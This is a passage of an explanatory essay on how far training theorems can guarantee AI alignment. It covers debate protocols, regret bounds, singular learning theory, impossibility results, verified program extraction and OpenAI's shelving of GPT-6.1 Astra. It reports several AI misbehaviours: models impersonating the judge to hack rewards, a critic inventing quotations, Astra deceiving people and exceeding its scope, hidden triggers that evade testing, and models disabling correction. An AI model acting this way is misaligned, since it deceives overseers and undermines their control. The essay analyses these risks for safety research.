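The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over questions, and Bob's right strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer for each subclaim. If her argument is less stable than an agreed limit s allows, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that give him at least a 1/s chance of picking one from any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn her conclusion.

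If the conclusion is wrong, Alice's wrong answers form such a set, so Bob picks one with probability at least 1/s. After d rounds, he has caught her with probability at least 1/s^d, without needing to know where the flaw was. In the drug example, he would pick at random among the studies Alice calls favourable. A truthful Alice with stable arguments never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate many times and reject her answer after a single loss. For s = 4 and d = 5, about 3,070 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Checking everything over the same five rounds, with 99 studies or subclaims at every step, would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

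Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking individual questions. This limit excludes many important arguments. A mathematical proof, for example, usually fails if any step fails, so s is as large as the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that Lean can check.

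### Are the winning answers true?

These theorems compare debate with an ideal process that explores every argument and has a person judge every final point. They don't establish whether that process finds the truth. People may consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, in which case training rewards the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues add that some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may be hard to defend step by step. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

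Even occasional errors by the judge can greatly increase the number of mistakes the learner makes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes, say, 20 mistakes if every verdict is right, but must make on the order of 20 × 100 if 100 verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, 100 wrong labels would add only a little more than 100 mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments in which debate made human judges more accurate, while its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline.

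Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

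This supports debate as a training method, but the game had a single critique and no recursion, so the game doesn't test the theorems. The critic didn't become honest. Late in training it rarely conceded, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and when the judge was weakened further, it invented quotations. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off below 77.3%, so the plateau could be an equilibrium of the game or a point where training got stuck.

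### Keeping the error rate low in deployment

A model that was honest in training may meet different questions in use. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue debate training throughout deployment, so that the model adapts. This works only if the mistakes it makes before adapting are affordable, a condition that Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, made precise with three quantities:

- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, assuming that an aligned system makes all later decisions.
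- k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a decision.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the total regret, the shortfall compared with an aligned system, to be O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant times ρk√T. To see why this is plausible, we can start with a history in which an aligned system makes every decision, then replace its decisions with the real system's one at a time. Each replacement increases the shortfall by at most ρ, and these increases add up to the total regret. Standard online learning theorems bound such sums.

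Suppose a bad decision costs at most $100, the delay is 10 decisions, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. With a constant of 1, the bound is $100 × 10 × √10,000 = $100,000, or $10 per decision. If every decision were as bad as possible, the loss would be $1 million. After a million decisions, the bound is $1 million, or $1 per decision.

Stochastic gradient descent meets this bound for convex losses. Christiano acknowledges that the bound is hard to prove for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold relative to the best model that training can find. The bound also assumes a perfect training objective. To account for debate leaving a fraction ε′ of answers wrong, Buhl and colleagues add a term, making the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T). With ε′ = 1%, the new term adds $1 per decision in the example, and more training doesn't reduce it.

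### Can the setting tolerate the errors?

The low-stakes condition assumes that no small set of decisions can do serious harm, which rules out the traps described in the previous section. Buhl and colleagues try to justify this assumption for the research agent. The agent has no outside connection, regular resets limit what it can build up over time, and a separately trained checker debates each paper several times. The company uses a paper only if it passes every time.

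They then assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in 9 million, but if they can cluster, the same average allows ten or more in up to 10% of runs. Experts would have to estimate the number of bad actions needed by analyzing possible attacks, and it could fall as continued training makes the agent more capable.

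The argument fails if a few actions can cause a catastrophe, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, under careful conditions, could do low-stakes research on how to make the later ones safe.

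## How far these guarantees are from alignment

The debate theorems concern the correctness of answers, but alignment researchers also want systems that are honest, have no hidden harmful goals, accept correction, and never do anything catastrophic in a new situation. No existing theorem about training establishes any of these properties for a large neural network, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to define them mathematically. The theorems also allow for rare errors and assume that deployment resembles training, but the training data do not determine how a model will behave in other situations.

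### Properties without a formula

A proof needs a specification precise enough that every model either meets it or doesn't. Someone could write a simple specification for each of the four properties today, but it would leave out much of what people mean by that property.

| Property | A version someone could specify today | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Answers match a list of verified answers | Questions whose answers nobody has verified |
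| No hidden harmful goals | No harmful output on a fixed set of test inputs | Goals that affect behaviour only on other inputs |
| Accepting correction | The system halts when it receives a stop signal | Talking people out of sending the signal |
| No catastrophic acts | The system never runs a command on a forbidden list | Harm done through permitted commands |

UK AISI chose honesty as its first target partly because it is easier to make precise than other aspects of alignment, but it still lists defining honesty formally as an open problem. Debate rewards correctness, which is a stricter standard than honesty because a system that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but wrong. A definition that captured this difference might let the debate theorems hold with less computing power and weaker stability conditions.

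Developers usually train against a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgements, as a substitute for what they want. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that such a model can only approximate what the developer wants, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and are often inconsistent. So even if a bound on the training loss proves that a chatbot comes within 1% of the best possible reward, the chatbot could still be far from what its developer intended.

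However, a specification doesn't have to be practical to compute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure from its weights, which requires a well-defined function that scores outputs, even if that function is too slow to run. One ARC researcher favours an AI that leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. Training such an AI would require distinguishing actions that improve the world from actions that only make the user think it has improved. The same researcher calls deciding what to align to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

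A specification also doesn't have to cover everything people value. A proof that a system never switches off its own monitoring would be useful even if the specification also forbade some harmless actions. This seems the stronger reply, because a cautious specification can be much simpler than an exact one. But this approach works only for actions that a program can recognize, which include deleting a log file but not persuading an engineer to delete it.

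### Errors that are rare but not random

An error rate of one in a million allows a thousand failures over a billion queries. That may be acceptable when each mistake does little harm and people can correct it. Christiano has suggested that neural networks already behave roughly as if they met a regret bound, since engineers can retrain them when conditions change. In his view, the harder case is a system that fails by disabling the mechanism meant to correct it. A single failure of this kind barely changes the average error rate, so a low error rate doesn't rule it out.

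UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model could control where they fall. Suppose a coding assistant gets one function in a million wrong. A random error would probably fall somewhere unimportant, but an assistant with a harmful goal could put it in the function that checks passwords. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a theorem about error rates can't distinguish them.

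Developers could give important functions more weight in the loss, but only if they know in advance which ones matter. This also loosens the bounds, because the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the largest possible loss. If the loss from one mistake can be 1,000 times that of an ordinary one, developers need a million times as many examples to keep the same margin.

UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single output determines the result. If three independent answers are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of one model may all fail on the same questions, and then the majority is still wrong 1% of the time. In *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, UK AISI also asks whether a system could learn from candidate actions before it carries any of them out.

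Ordinary testing takes many trials to establish very low failure rates. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion trials without a failure. ARC wants to calculate the rate from the model's structure, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. Its main rule is never to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

ARC illustrates the rule with whole numbers below 2³⁰, scoring each +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 sampled numbers have a total score of 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates the average for all the numbers as 0.04. ARC's estimator treats the two kinds as balanced among the unsampled numbers, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004.

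For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. Training adds structure that such an estimate misses. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, because cryptography suggests that someone could scramble the finished weights so thoroughly that nobody could recover the structure from them. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step, and its estimates rest on heuristic assumptions, not proofs.

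### Situations that training did not include

Most of the guarantees in earlier sections assume that deployment data come from the same distribution as the training data. They can still hold in a weaker form if the two distributions differ by a limited amount. For example, if a model errs on 0.1% of inputs from the training distribution, and no input is more than 100 times as likely in deployment as in training, the error rate in deployment is at most 10%. This argument gives no limit if deployment includes inputs that had zero probability in training.

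Robustness certificates cover inputs outside the training distribution, but only those very close to a given input. A certificate that allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255, for example, doesn't cover replacing a forest background with a kitchen. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail to recognize an insect on an unusual background.

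The problem is worse if a model can find even one reliable difference between training and deployment, a possibility raised earlier about Kalai's simulated environments. Suppose a model behaves well until someone publishes the factors of a particular 600-digit number. Testers who don't know the factors can't fake this event, because the model can check any proposed factors by multiplying them. The model would pass all 299 simulated runs, and would still pass if testers ran more. This case is extreme, but it shows that simulation can't rule out every trigger.

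Continued training during deployment helps with gradual change, but UK AISI notes that it gives only an average-case bound, so individual errors can still occur. Another idea is to find the contexts in which a model would behave badly and add them to the training data, but nobody has a general method for finding them.

A guarantee that covers every input still holds under distribution shift. The shield on the car in the earlier example works for any distribution of roads, as long as its model of the brakes is correct. Distribution shift is therefore not a fundamental barrier to proving properties that someone can write as a formula.

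### Equal scores, different mechanisms

Even perfect performance in training doesn't determine what a model has learned. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that two networks can do equally well on the training data while working differently inside, and so behave differently on other inputs. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

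A generalization bound doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. If the coin is at the right end of every training level, the policies "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on those levels and on any number of new levels of the same kind. The bound covers only such levels, so it gives both policies the same guarantee.

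Differences between training runs give more reason to take this seriously. In the experiments described earlier, changing only the random seed changed many of a language model's individual answers and how harmful a fine-tuned model was. Neither experiment showed one seed producing an honest model and another producing a deceptive one. UK AISI raises that possibility but gives no measurements.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the answer is to understand which solutions training prefers. They draw on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. For n training examples, the total probability of the weights near a solution is roughly proportional to

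e^(−nℓ) · n^(−λ),

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity.

To see what λ measures, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and loss a² + b². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. If the loss is instead a², so that b has no effect, they form a strip of width 2√ε, which shrinks more slowly as ε falls. The coefficient λ is the power of ε, so it is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. The second solution counts as simpler because more of the nearby settings are almost as good.

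Now suppose an aligned solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a misaligned one but a λ that is 50 higher. The misaligned solution is more probable until n/ln n reaches 50/0.001 = 50,000, which happens at about 670,000 examples. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds switch abruptly from about e⁶⁵ to 1 for the misaligned solution at 600,000 examples to about e²⁷ to 1 for the aligned one at 700,000. So even if the aligned solution alone has the lowest loss, the misaligned one can be more probable when there is too little data.

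The formula doesn't determine which solution is simpler, so this is not evidence that misalignment is likely. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about much the same question for deceptive programs. Singular learning theory replaces program length with a quantity that researchers can estimate in trained networks.

The experimental evidence is limited to small models so far. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. The models first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one that memorized the training tasks and had a higher λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as the predicted pattern, with training steps in place of data. They acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights under Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a guide to what training will produce.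 UK AISI still considers the theory promising, because standard convergence theorems require convex losses.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs of alignment, although researchers who argue that such proofs are impossible in principle often cite it. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as never outputting a certain word. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. But the property may still be provable for a particular program, or for every program that a restricted method can produce. For example, the perceptron in Rocq and the L* learner in Lean both have proofs about what they compute.

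*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with other known results to argue that no verifier that labels any given system aligned or unaligned can be sound and complete and also run in polynomial time.

Under the first theorem, a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks can't be fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For architectures that can run any program, no such verifier exists. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not in this second group, because they have limited context and finite precision. The theorem applies to verifiers that must work on every network in a class, including networks that nobody who wanted a proof would build.

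The second theorem states that a sound and fast verifier can't be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that range gets the same outputs from both, so it must approve both or reject both.

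The proof assumes that a verifier can only try inputs. A verifier that could open the file and read θ = 0.04 would have the answer immediately. The theorem is therefore a sound objection to black-box testing, but not to proofs that use the weights or the training code, as almost all proofs in this field do.

Neither theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and fast but incomplete, and Agarwal agrees that such verifiers exist. A developer only needs to certify the system they want to use, not every aligned system. Agarwal trained a small network whose output should be at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds confirmed this for a region covering 49% of the square but were inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. A designer could instead add a final step that raises any lower output to 0.5 whenever the input is in the square. The property would then hold for every set of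 weights, so no verifier would need to run a search. Restricting the design can reduce performance, as certified training does, but it doesn't make certification impossible.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* attacks the assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall from the best possible model into three parts:

- approximation error, because the architecture can't represent every function
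- estimation error, because the data are finite
- optimization error, because training stops before finding the best weights.

They argue that the total error is almost never zero in practice, which rules out exact optimality. They treat each part of the error as non-negative, but optimization error can be negative, since stopping early sometimes gives a model that does better on new data. Most of the guarantees in earlier sections don't require exact optimality. A PAC guarantee allows an error of ε, and a shield works with any weights.

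Their other argument concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. A model's expected true score is then half its proxy score, so a model with a proxy score of 20 has an expected true score of 10. If the error is occasionally enormous but the true score isn't, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from error, and the expected true score falls toward zero. In some other settings, further optimization makes the true score worse without limit.

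The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody can check which case applies to a real system, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI, for example by stopping training early. The argument makes the missing specification more worrying but doesn't add a separate barrier to proof. When the property is itself a formula, such as a stopping distance, the proxy and the goal are the same, so optimization has no difference to exploit.

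### Extracting verified programs from networks

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposes using the most powerful networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs. The networks themselves would not be deployed, so nothing would need to be proved about them. A person writes the specification, and the AI produces the code and a proof that the code meets it. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a checker of about 300 lines of Python can confirm it.

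Tegmark calls this "vericoding" and reports success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code is correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures date from 2025, and AI has since written much longer proofs, including the 30,000 lines of Lean described earlier.

If a procedure returns a program only when a checker accepts a proof that the program meets its specification, then every program it returns will meet that specification, whatever the seed or hidden goals of the network that wrote it. Rare errors, distribution shift and underdetermination cannot make the program violate its specification, provided that the specification covers every input the program will receive.

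The specification becomes more important because an untrusted network can choose any program that meets it. UK AISI points out that open-ended tasks such as coding have a huge number of valid solutions, so a model could pick one that helps it later. A sorting program could be provably correct and still reveal secret data through the time it takes to run. UK AISI would like a search method that chooses among valid solutions randomly enough that a model can't exploit the choice, but nobody has formally defined this property.

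It's also unclear how much of a network's knowledge could be extracted as a program of this kind. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, so a superintelligent system could turn much of what it knows into such programs. Even if he is right, an extracted program for recognizing pedestrians would still lack a specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

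AI companies currently rely on testing. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

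Tests of the finished model found these problems, and no theorem about training had predicted or excluded them. OpenAI had described the same model as state-of-the-art in software engineering, science and other areas, so good performance on tasks did not ensure honesty. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described an approach combining alignment tests, isolated environments, safeguards and monitoring.

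The decision resembles the "no solution found" result of a Seldonian algorithm. Both properties are easier to specify than honesty in general, since a program can compare a model's actions with its permissions and its reports with a log. A developer could build these comparisons into training and get the same kind of statistical guarantee. The guarantee would still cover only average behaviour on tasks like those in the test. It would not cover a model that recognizes the test and may behave differently elsewhere.

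Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. Outside control of the tests would also help with the problem described earlier, that a bad model can pass by chance if a developer keeps retesting.
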